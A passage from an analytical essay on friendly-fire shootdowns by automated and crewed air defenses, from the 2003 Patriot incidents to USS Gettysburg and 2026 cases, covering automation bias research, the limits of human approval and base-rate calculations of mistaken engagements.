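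McCarthy notes that nobody can remove the hazard of friendly aircraft flying within range of the missiles, because the mission needs both. Planners can only separate them in space as much as possible. Some arrangements for this evidently existed by April, since White had written to his family about "a maze of airborne highways" that steered pilots away from the Patriots. The published findings don't establish whether he was on one of those routes.

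The findings also contain no mention of a limit on how long a battery could stay in automatic mode. A minimum delay before firing would have protected the Tornado better than a limit on time in any mode, but the battery's crew had been trained to fire quickly. One interceptor is enough to destroy a jet, so a limited supply of interceptors could have prevented only a long series of mistakes.

The firing software stayed within its engagement envelope in both shootdowns. No inquiry reported that it had left the envelope by launching from a launcher on standby, firing in semi-automatic mode without approval, or engaging a track that met none of the criteria. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also obeyed its rules of engagement. In the F/A-18 case, people violated procedures when they brought the battery to launch status, but the software then did what its settings allowed.

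*Machine Failing* criticizes investigators for defining a software failure as code that doesn't meet its requirements. Under that definition, the software that selected and engaged the Tornado probably worked. The false track that Hawley describes would count as a failure, but it was a sensing failure that occurred before any rule about firing applied. A monitor that checked only for forbidden launches would have allowed both shots.

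The 2003 shootdowns show a limit of trying to make a powerful defensive system safe mainly by confining it. Each engagement used a missile or two, lasted no more than a few minutes and ended when the target was gone, so it met Drexler's description of a service with bounded results, resources and time. Confinement limited the harm to one aircraft at a time, but it couldn't ensure that the aircraft was an enemy.

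### Restrictions after the second shootdown

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defense. A battery then needed specific permission for each engagement. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

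Trench Art adds that commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF because encrypted replies often didn't arrive. The commanders apparently accepted the risk that an enemy might copy the unencrypted replies.

An Army briefing on lessons from the war urged units to make "every effort" to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive presented this as advice against automatic operation. But air defenders also call a battery "autonomous" when it is cut off from its headquarters, as the RAF board did with the battery that shot down the Tornado, and the briefing may have used the word in that sense. Automatic operation and isolation need different remedies, because a battery with no data link can misidentify a jet even when a person approves every shot.

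The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, explains that it has the same practical effect as putting launchers on standby, but operators must explicitly consent to engaging a track. This again separates getting ready to fire from agreeing to fire. The drawback is the delay that led crews to use automatic mode against Scuds in 1991.

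## Why human supervisors miss the machine's errors

Under Weapon Safe, a Patriot operator must consent to each engagement, but this protects a friendly aircraft only if the operator checks the track first. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, doubted that Patriot crews were checking. He saw what he called a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation", and he asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain them. Hawley and his colleagues took on what became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

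### The Patriot Vigilance project

Official boards had already reconstructed the shootdowns of 2003, so Vane wanted to know how air defenders had got into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable. The team read the boards' documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, watched crews train and briefed him in October 2004. Hawley later traced the problem to a chain of causes that began long before the war.

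The problem starts with what the team called undisciplined automation. Patriot's designers automated what they could and expected operators to "take care of" the rest. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train operators for them. They also did not work out how reliably the crew and the computer would make decisions together.

Crews lacked the knowledge they needed to catch mistakes. When Patriot misclassified tracks in operational tests, developers looked for technical fixes, including artificial intelligence, but operator training and the units' standing procedures didn't cover the test results. Crews went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so they had less reason to doubt the symbol on the screen.

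Training made this worse. Crews practiced air battles much as they practiced setting up the equipment, by repeating a fixed routine on which their units graded them. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" for crews' resulting belief that being good at drills makes them ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery's control station and the battalion's coordination center, the two places where someone could most easily have stopped a bad shot. Hawley argues that all this made automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports or recommends, the likely outcome. The crews had done what the Army taught them to do, and Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the findings contained no surprises.

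The chain is plausible, but it was reconstructed after the fact and can't show how much each cause contributed. Automation bias also doesn't fit the two shootdowns equally well. The crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence against the missile symbol, since they had no IFF reply and no data link to headquarters. Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown conflict. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses in which the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That would be a clear case of the bias, but in Hawley's own 2017 account, an order to ready the launchers set off the shot, so nobody approved a recommendation.

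### What monitoring asks of people

Better crews would still have faced some ordinary human limits. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reviews research showing that even highly motivated people find it hard to spend more than about half an hour watching a display on which little is happening. Designers sometimes respond by making operators keep a log, but they can fill it in without thinking about what the entries mean.

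Supervisors also tend to lose situation awareness, which means noticing what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. People who control a process by hand gain much of this awareness from doing the work, but supervisors have to get it from watching, so they are slower to notice a problem and to take over.

That delay matters a lot when there is little time to decide. The British inquiry estimated that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, while Hawley's 2007 report puts the time at less than ten seconds. In either case, an operator who had been passively watching had to suspect the label, look for evidence against it and act within that time.

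Operators' skills also fade. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in the 1980s that automated plants might be "riding on the skills" of people who had once run them by hand, and she asked where later operators would get those skills. Patriot had been in service for 19 years by 2003, so many of its operators had probably never worked on an older, more manual system. Pilots can maintain their skills in simulators, but simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has discovered.

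### Experiments on automation bias

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that psychologists divide the errors into two kinds. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. An error of commission is following the machine when it is wrong.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how often people miss events that a computer aid misses and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task with a set of gauges to watch. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent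 for students with only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, and again did worse than those without it.

Professionals make errors with AI advice similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The experimenters had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. This partly supports Hawley's emphasis on expertise, because the most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice more than twice as often as the least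 experienced. But even without the pressure of a missile attack, they misgraded more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew more. A brief introduction to an automated weapon might therefore make a crew trust it more than they would with no introduction, although a survey of the public is weak evidence of how soldiers behave.

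Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, cite research in which more reliable automation did greater damage when it failed, because people had stopped checking. Even a sensible operator may stop checking after seeing only correct recommendations. If a system is right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, an operator who has seen 50 recommendations has a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never having seen a wrong one.

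### Approval without control

Hawley concludes that poorly trained operators and extensive automation can add up to "a de facto fully automated system", even when the rules require a person to approve each shot. The comparison of lives for the Stark can make this more precise. It assumed that a person who must approve each shot never approves a bad one. Suppose instead that the person rejects only a fraction c of the bad ones. Automatic mode then costs fewer lives on average when

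p × m × A > (1 − p) × c × B

or, rearranged, when p is greater than cB / (cB + mA). As before, p is the chance that a qualifying track is a real missile, m is the chance that approval comes too late, and A and B are the deaths from a missile hit and a mistaken shot.

If the operator rejects every bad recommendation (c = 1) and the airliner carries 200 people, automatic mode is better than requiring approval only if at least 86 percent of qualifying tracks are real missiles. If the operator rejects one bad recommendation in five, roughly as the least experienced radiologists did, that threshold falls to about 55 percent. If the operator rejects none, it falls to zero, because approval then adds delay and no protection. Automatic fire is no safer when the operator checks poorly, but requiring approval gives a navy or army less safety than it thinks, and the delay still causes it to miss missiles.

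Hawley also doubts that better people would entirely solve the problem. Engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to spot its errors. In a 2006 report, Hawley and colleagues say human limitations make this expectation "nearly impossible" to meet. In 2017, he wrote, in a passage quoted by Brookings, that people are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of supervisory control.

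He doesn't conclude that the Army should remove human operators. His team thought that design and training could manage the risk but not eliminate it, and the 2006 report proposed a definition of "positive human control", the requirement that he later complained nobody had clearly defined. Under the proposal, a firing decision meets the requirement only if the operator reaches it through conscious problem solving, not by uncritically accepting the computer's advice. Pressing a button to approve would not be enough by itself, and an inspector could not tell from the firing record alone whether an operator had met the requirement.

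### A weak norm of human control

Bode and Watts see the same weakness well beyond Patriot. At least 89 militaries operate air defenses that can identify, track and intercept targets, and successive upgrades have automated more of the work. Bode and Watts say militaries have accepted a minimal role for operators as an unspoken norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate that policymakers never stated openly. They think operators are unintentionally "set up to fail", but after an accident officials often blame human error, which draws attention to the operators and away from the job they were given.

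Bode and Watts have good evidence that operators often have little real control. Their evidence that militaries accept this as a norm is weaker, because they infer what militaries find acceptable mainly from what militaries do. An army might consider a weak form of supervision bad but use it because it sees no better way to stop a ballistic missile. Bode and Watts acknowledge that accidents have led to some tactical changes but think these fell short of a real reassessment, and the history of Patriot after 2003 mostly supports that view.

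### Changes to Patriot crews and command

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". According to Brookings, a later Army manual tightened the rules to reduce fratricide, allowing crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do.

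The new rule has the same gap as the 2003 limit on permitted targets. If the computer mislabels a jet as a missile, as it did with the Tornado, the jet falls under the exception.

In tests of the Army's other main change, a larger battalion command post, crews repeated many of the earlier mistakes. Hawley cautions that the crews were so poorly trained that nobody could tell whether the software, the command post or the training was at fault. Testers also rewrote parts of the scenarios to work around the crews' weaknesses. The request to release the software still mostly left out the human problems. Army rules required a plan to fix faulty equipment, but the evaluators had no authority to demand one for faulty training, which was the responsibility of other commands.

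Time was part of the training problem. Hawley and colleagues compared how long it took to qualify for a Patriot control station with two similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

According to the cited research, basic expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. Eight months at that pace is about 1,700 hours, and more than half of the American enlisted operators' initial course went to maintenance. The comparison shows that Israel's military, using the same weapon, thought the job needed more than three times as much preparation. It doesn't include error rates, so it can't show that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes.

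### Army and Navy practice compared

A more hopeful view is that organizations can choose how much their people defer to a machine. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has broadly similar automatic functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track and lets them identify it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. It also warns in its training material that IFF equipment may be faulty.

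The comparison shows that two services can run similar machines very differently, but it is much less clear whether the Navy's way is safer. A service that prefers human judgment isn't always more cautious. The same training manual tells sailors that if time is short and they can't get a correct IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes misread a correct display and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues accept that accidents can happen under either approach, and a month after they published, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18.

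The Navy spent more than ten years studying decision-making after the Vincennes disaster. According to Hawley and colleagues, it concluded that Aegis crews should practice adapting to ambiguous situations and should train as whole teams. Hawley's team wanted the same for Patriot crews, and also used "high-reliability organizations" as a model, such as air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. People in these organizations treat a near miss as a symptom of something wrong with the whole system, distrust simple explanations, and let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank. By that standard, the false tracks that the Patriot battalion in Kuwait reported daily before the invasion were symptoms of a system-wide problem.

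These organizations are hard to copy. Some had to build a separate culture that put them at odds with their parent organizations, and people find it difficult to stay wary for years. The researchers who described them also chose organizations that had already done well, so the shared habits may not be what made them safe. And air traffic controllers handle real traffic every working day and soon learn of their mistakes, while a Patriot crew may serve a whole tour without firing.

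### Evidence on remedies

Hawley's team worked with the Air Defense School to try its own remedy, a demonstration course built around deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat difficult parts of the job under an expert who corrects them. They ran the course with soldiers from an operational unit. Armed Forces Journal reports good results but gives no figures, and the people who judged the course had helped to design it. Units gained access to the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving operators to new posts before they could become expert. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing again found that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

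Laboratory evidence is more precise, though further from combat. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt compared people working alone with two-person crews and varied their instructions. Training that explained automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Adding a second person reduced neither kind of error. The training result is encouraging for Patriot, because following a wrong label is an error of commission. The crew result is a reason not to count the people at a console as separate safeguards, since they usually look at the same display.

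## Other mistaken engagements by ships, batteries and pilots

Wrong labels and weak checking occurred together in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Machine error and human error are easier to tell apart in other incidents. The crew of one American cruiser misread correct information from the ship's computer. On a frigate, a gun in automatic mode fired at the wrong target. Fighter pilots have also shot down friendly aircraft with no automated defense involved.

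### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The airliner flew toward the ship on its normal route to Dubai. Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had recordings from the ship's Aegis computers. The recorded data were largely correct and showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor, with its transponder sending a civilian code. When the ship fired, the airliner was at about 12,000 feet (3,700 meters) and 380 knots. But people in the combat information center reported that it was descending and speeding up. An operator also reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.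 He may have left his IFF set aimed at the area around the airport, where it could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to shoot. He gave the order and turned the key that allowed a launch, so Aegis was not firing automatically. The investigators called the crew's mistake "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and made the information fit one. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

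The displays on Vincennes made the mistake easier to make. The large screens showed a contact's position and heading, but not its altitude. To learn whether it was climbing, an operator had to read figures off a small display and compare them over time, during a gun battle.

If the computer had made the decision, an automatic rule for sea-skimming missiles would have spared the airliner, which was thousands of meters too high to trigger it. A looser rule, covering any hostile aircraft that came close, might not have. People on an Aegis ship can set a track's identity themselves, so a rule that relied on this crew's identification would have repeated the crew's mistake.

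### Phalanx and Iron Dome

The accident involving the frigate USS Jarrett was much closer to a pure machine error. On February 25, 1991, the day of the Dhahran attack, Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at a group of allied ships in the Gulf. According to NavWeaps, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff to decoy it. Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in an automatic mode, targeted the chaff cloud and fired a burst. Four rounds hit Missouri, about 5 kilometers away, but hurt nobody. A missile from the British destroyer HMS Gloucester destroyed the Silkworm.

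NavWeaps calls this a malfunction, and the gun's threat logic supports that. A chaff cloud drifts with the wind, so it should have been too slow to meet the gun's minimum speed for a threat. Perhaps the radar measured the cloud's motion incorrectly, or an operator had set the minimum very low. In either case, no one on Jarrett had picked the chaff as a target.

The accident also suggests that a mistaken launch by an automatic decoy system can do more harm than wasting a decoy. Missouri's chaff was harmless until another ship's gun reacted to it. Each crew could have judged its own settings reasonable without considering how the two systems would affect each other.

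Phalanx's engagement envelope also confines its fire less than it appears to, because bullets that miss can come down outside it. NavWeaps reports that the bullets can travel 5,500 meters, well beyond the gun's effective range. For this reason, the US Army's land version, which protects bases in Iraq, fires rounds that destroy themselves in flight.

Manual control didn't prevent the next accident. On June 4, 1996, an American A-6 was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during a gunnery exercise. The ship's radar locked onto the aircraft instead of the target, and its Phalanx gun shot the aircraft down. Both crew members ejected safely. A review board found that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire before the A-6 was out of the engagement envelope.

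Yugiri's radar tracked the aircraft instead of the target. This error was fairly predictable, because the two were moving along the same path and a radar has no information about which one the crew is supposed to hit. The exercise relied on the officer to hold fire until the aircraft was out of danger.

Ships had similar trouble long before Phalanx. The NavWeaps writer served on an American destroyer in 1967 and recalls its gun-control radar following a tow cable toward the towing aircraft until a shell cut the cable. Operators had been warned about this fault. NavWeaps is a secondary source for the Jarrett and Yugiri accidents, so its details about them deserve some caution.

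In May 2021, during eleven days of fighting with Hamas, an Iron Dome interceptor reportedly shot down a Skylark, a small Israeli surveillance drone, by mistake. The battery's mode, what its screens showed and who approved the launch are not public, so the error can't be attributed to either the machine or the crew.

The choice of target suggests that Iron Dome is probably weak at telling friendly drones from hostile ones. Because a drone can steer, predicting where it will land doesn't keep the battery from shooting at a friendly one. The battery has to rely on identification instead, and a small friendly drone can look very much like a small hostile one.

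### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, in the Red Sea, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman for Houthi cruise missiles. They shot down one and narrowly missed the other. Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misread good data, the Gettysburg crew lacked data that they thought they had.

Old equipment is an unlikely explanation. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to complete a deep modernization, which included its air defenses. It was also the strike group's air defense commander, responsible for protecting the other ships from air attack.

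But Gettysburg had little practice working with that group. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Marine Corps Times quoted one strike group official who told investigators that there had been no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

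Two systems that help a ship recognize friendly jets, IFF and Link 16, had also been failing for weeks. Link 16 is a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and tracks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several intermittent IFF faults. Old replies stayed on the screen, replies in the newest encrypted mode did not appear, and replies failed to match up with tracks from the network that combines different ships' radar data.

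On the evening of December 21, the carrier's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg had not helped plan the attack, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave and return. Link 16 was down from about six o'clock until just after nine. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to air defense. This surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to raise concerns.

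As the jets headed home, a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information center. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. The ship's IFF was not working properly, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know this. People on Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

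The returning jets therefore appeared as unknown contacts, and the team mistook them for missiles. A jet landing on a carrier descends as it flies toward the ships, as many anti-ship missiles do.

Not knowing about the IFF fault was probably worse than the fault itself, because it changed what silence meant. Let r be the chance that a friendly aircraft's reply reaches the operator's screen. A missile never replies, so the absence of a reply multiplies the odds that a contact is a missile by

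1 / (1 − r).

Suppose an operator thinks r is 95 percent and that one unknown contact in ten is a missile. Seeing no reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 20, which raises the probability from 10 to about 69 percent. If the equipment is dead, r is zero and the probability should stay at 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a careful operator could treat a missing reply as strong evidence when it was no evidence at all. The investigation blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

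Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The two airmen in the first jet, which had been refueling other aircraft, at first thought the missile was chasing a drone. They ejected when it turned toward them, just before it hit. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then a missile coming at them. They accelerated and nearly ejected, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

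Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's staff got its first sign of serious trouble from the group's lawyer, who saw friendly symbols on a track that the crew had identified as a missile. The battle watch captain, the staff officer who could have canceled an engagement, took almost five minutes to order the ship to hold or cease fire. Under the Navy's command by negation, silence during that time counted as consent. An objection would have had to arrive within about a minute to stop the second launch.

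Published accounts don't specify the Aegis mode, but fully automatic mode is unlikely because investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision. They found that the decision was wrong given all the information available to him, though earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. His team could not help him understand the situation. Business Insider adds that fatigue may have contributed and that there was some confusion about whether the Houthi attack was over. The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025 and has not disclosed its other penalties.

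The Navy's public explanation mostly blames people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites poor cohesion, a lack of joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues who challenge a bad decision. That summary doesn't mention IFF. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, but also describes how the IFF and radar faults caused the jets to appear as unknown.

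The Navy's later repairs suggest that the equipment mattered a lot. Since the accident, the service has invested more than $55 million in correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board," not just cruisers, so the Gettysburg crew that shot down a jet was probably not the only one that had been relying on unreliable IFF.

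The system on Gettysburg made a milder mistake than the Patriot that shot down the Tornado. Patriot's software labeled the Tornado as a missile, while Gettysburg's screens labeled the F/A-18s as unknown and the watch team judged them to be a threat. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the watch team that the jets were friendly. However, the missing IFF replies made the error look reasonable.

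After losing the Tornado, the RAF asked for a cockpit warning whenever a transponder failed. A ship's watch team needs a similar warning when its own IFF set fails. Retraining can teach operators to doubt a missing reply, but they would doubt it much more readily if the display showed that replies weren't getting through.

In February 2024, during the same campaign, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 drone, but according to Business Insider, a malfunction in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching it.

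### Mistakes by fighter pilots

Pilots make the same kind of mistake, even though they often see the target directly and have much more control than a Patriot operator in automatic mode, because they choose the target and pull the trigger. In 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The F-15 pilots had flown close enough to identify the helicopters by eye but misidentified them.

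The war with Iran has produced two more cases, neither of which has a published explanation. On the morning of March 2, 2026, local time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. All six people aboard ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). That phrase suggested a missile battery, and early rumors blamed one.

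The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with initial accounts, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three (TWZ, 2026). *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) cites an unnamed American official who said the pilot launched three missiles, and another who said this happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. One drone had hit a base and killed six Americans.

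*Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes unconfirmed video that supports the fighter account. The video seems to show an F/A-18 and an F-15E close together, probably within sight of each other. The weapon was likely a Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that in such a shot, the jet's radar tracks the target and its computer signals when the missile can reach it, but the missile launches only when the pilot presses the trigger. The signal does not show whose aircraft the target is.

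The former pilot found the incident baffling. He could imagine one accidental launch, but not three. His best explanation, which he thought barely plausible, was that a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot had "seen what he wanted to see". If so, the pilot made the same kind of error as the crew of the Vincennes, at close range and in daylight.

Later reports haven't settled the cause. In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level bombing raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the jets. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reported the claim but described the account of a single F/A-18 as uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still cites only the American statement from March. The fighter explanation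 is the most likely for now, mainly because the video and the officials' accounts agree.

Even less is known about the F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026. Two days later CENTCOM said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". The pilot was in good condition, and a full investigation was under way. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that a US official confirmed American forces had fired on the jet. But Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, says it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

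CENTCOM's statement doesn't identify the other aircraft or its weapon. Pitas and Lang (2026) report in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that Iran's armed forces said the aircraft was another F-16, while an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account. If it was an F-16, its pilot almost certainly fired the weapon.

The Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term is vaguer about both the victim and the cause. It could cover a radar that tracked the wrong object, a crew that misread a correct display or a pilot who misidentified a jet by eye.

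### Whether automation raises the rate

| Case | Mode | What the equipment showed | Who decided to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Not fully automatic | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | The captain |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic | A chaff cloud treated as a threat | The gun's software |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Manual | A lock on the towing aircraft | The gunnery officer |
| Iron Dome, 2021 | Not public | Not public | Not public |
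| Gettysburg, 2024 | Probably not fully automatic | Unknown contacts | The captain |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Crewed fighter, reportedly | Not public | The pilot, reportedly |
| F-16 near Hormuz, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Only one of these cases certainly involved software choosing the target and firing without a person's decision, and that case did the least damage. This doesn't show that people are more dangerous than automatic fire, because the cases give a count of accidents rather than a rate.

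To get a rate, one also needs to know how often each mode had a chance to make a mistake. Let e be the share of mistakes that happened in automatic mode, and f the share of operating time spent in that mode with friendly forces in range. The mistake rate in automatic mode, divided by the rate in all other modes, is then

(e / f) ÷ ((1 − e) / (1 − f)).

One of the four ship accidents happened in automatic mode. If ships spend 2 percent of the time in that mode, mistakes are about 16 times as frequent in it as in the other modes. If they spend half the time in it, mistakes are only a third as frequent. Navies don't publish the actual share. Four accidents are also far too few for a reliable estimate, and adding the two Patriot shootdowns wouldn't help much, since accounts of the Tornado shootdown disagree on which mode the battery was in.

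Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because crews tend to choose automatic mode when they expect an attack, and an attack also makes people more likely to misjudge a contact. Vincennes, Jarrett, Gettysburg and apparently the Kuwaiti pilot fired at the wrong target during or just after an attack or battle. A higher rate of mistaken engagements in automatic mode might therefore result from the danger that led crews to choose it. A fair comparison would need similar crews facing similar attacks in different modes.

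The weapons also differ. The death toll of 290 on Flight 655 is better evidence of the long range of Aegis missiles and the traffic around the ship than of whether people or computers make more mistakes.

The cases show that a human decision is not enough to prevent fratricide. People aboard Vincennes, Yugiri and Gettysburg ordered the shots, and two of those crews had evidence that the target was friendly or civilian. The cases also weaken the claim that better automation would remove the problem, since modern equipment on Gettysburg led its crew to misinterpret a missing reply.

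The benefit of human judgment is harder to count because it consists mostly of shots not fired. In 2003, two Patriot crews distrusted their screens and waited. Gettysburg's crew targeted a third jet but held fire, although the public findings don't make clear why. In automatic mode, the ship would probably have fired at that jet too if the jet met the same criteria as the first two.

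## Error rates, crowded skies and enemy pressure

Navies don't publish the operating hours needed to compare automatic mode with the other modes. Official counts for Patriot in 2003 do allow a simpler calculation, the rate at which batteries shot down friendly aircraft per flight. That rate was very low, but nearly a fifth of the American batteries' engagements were mistakes.

### The base-rate calculation

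The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the war, lists 41,404 coalition sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in 30 days. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, or about 5 per 100,000 sorties. They also engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1.

Bayes' rule converts the chance that a friendly aircraft draws a shot into the chance that a shot is aimed at a friendly aircraft:

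P(friendly | shot) = P(shot | friendly) × P(friendly) / P(shot)

P(shot) adds up the two ways a shot can happen:

P(shot) = P(shot | friendly) × P(friendly) + P(shot | missile) × P(missile)

Treat the 41,000 sorties and nine missiles as 41,009 objects. A friendly sortie drew a shot with probability 2/41,000, and every one of the nine missiles drew one. The totals cancel, which leaves

P(friendly | shot) = 2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18 percent.

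Dividing two by eleven gives the same answer, but Bayes' rule separates the weapon's error rate from the number of missiles and aircraft around it. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas and Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent of engagements, even though the weapon was no better at recognizing a jet.

To keep wrong shots under 1 percent with only nine missiles, the error rate e per sortie would have to satisfy

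41,000e / (41,000e + 9) < 0.01,

which means that e must be below about 1 in 450,000. That is 22 times lower than the actual rate. It amounts to one mistaken shot in eleven wars of this size, against 99 correct ones.

Proving that a weapon was that reliable would be hard. After n flights without a mistake, we can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 450,000 would take about 1.35 million flights without a mistake, as many as in 33 such wars. Scharre warns that officials may be satisfied with much less. Over millions of encounters, a 1-in-10,000 chance of fratricide, which sounds safe, would mean hundreds of friendly aircraft shot down.

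The calculation simplifies a good deal:

- The sortie count leaves out special operations, Army helicopters and some coalition flights. It includes tankers and transports that may never have come near a battery.
- One sortie could pass several of the 60 or so batteries. The Defense Science Board thought the possible sightings of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions, so the error rate per sighting was far below 5 per 100,000. The 18 percent stays the same either way, but a 1 percent target per sighting would be correspondingly stricter.
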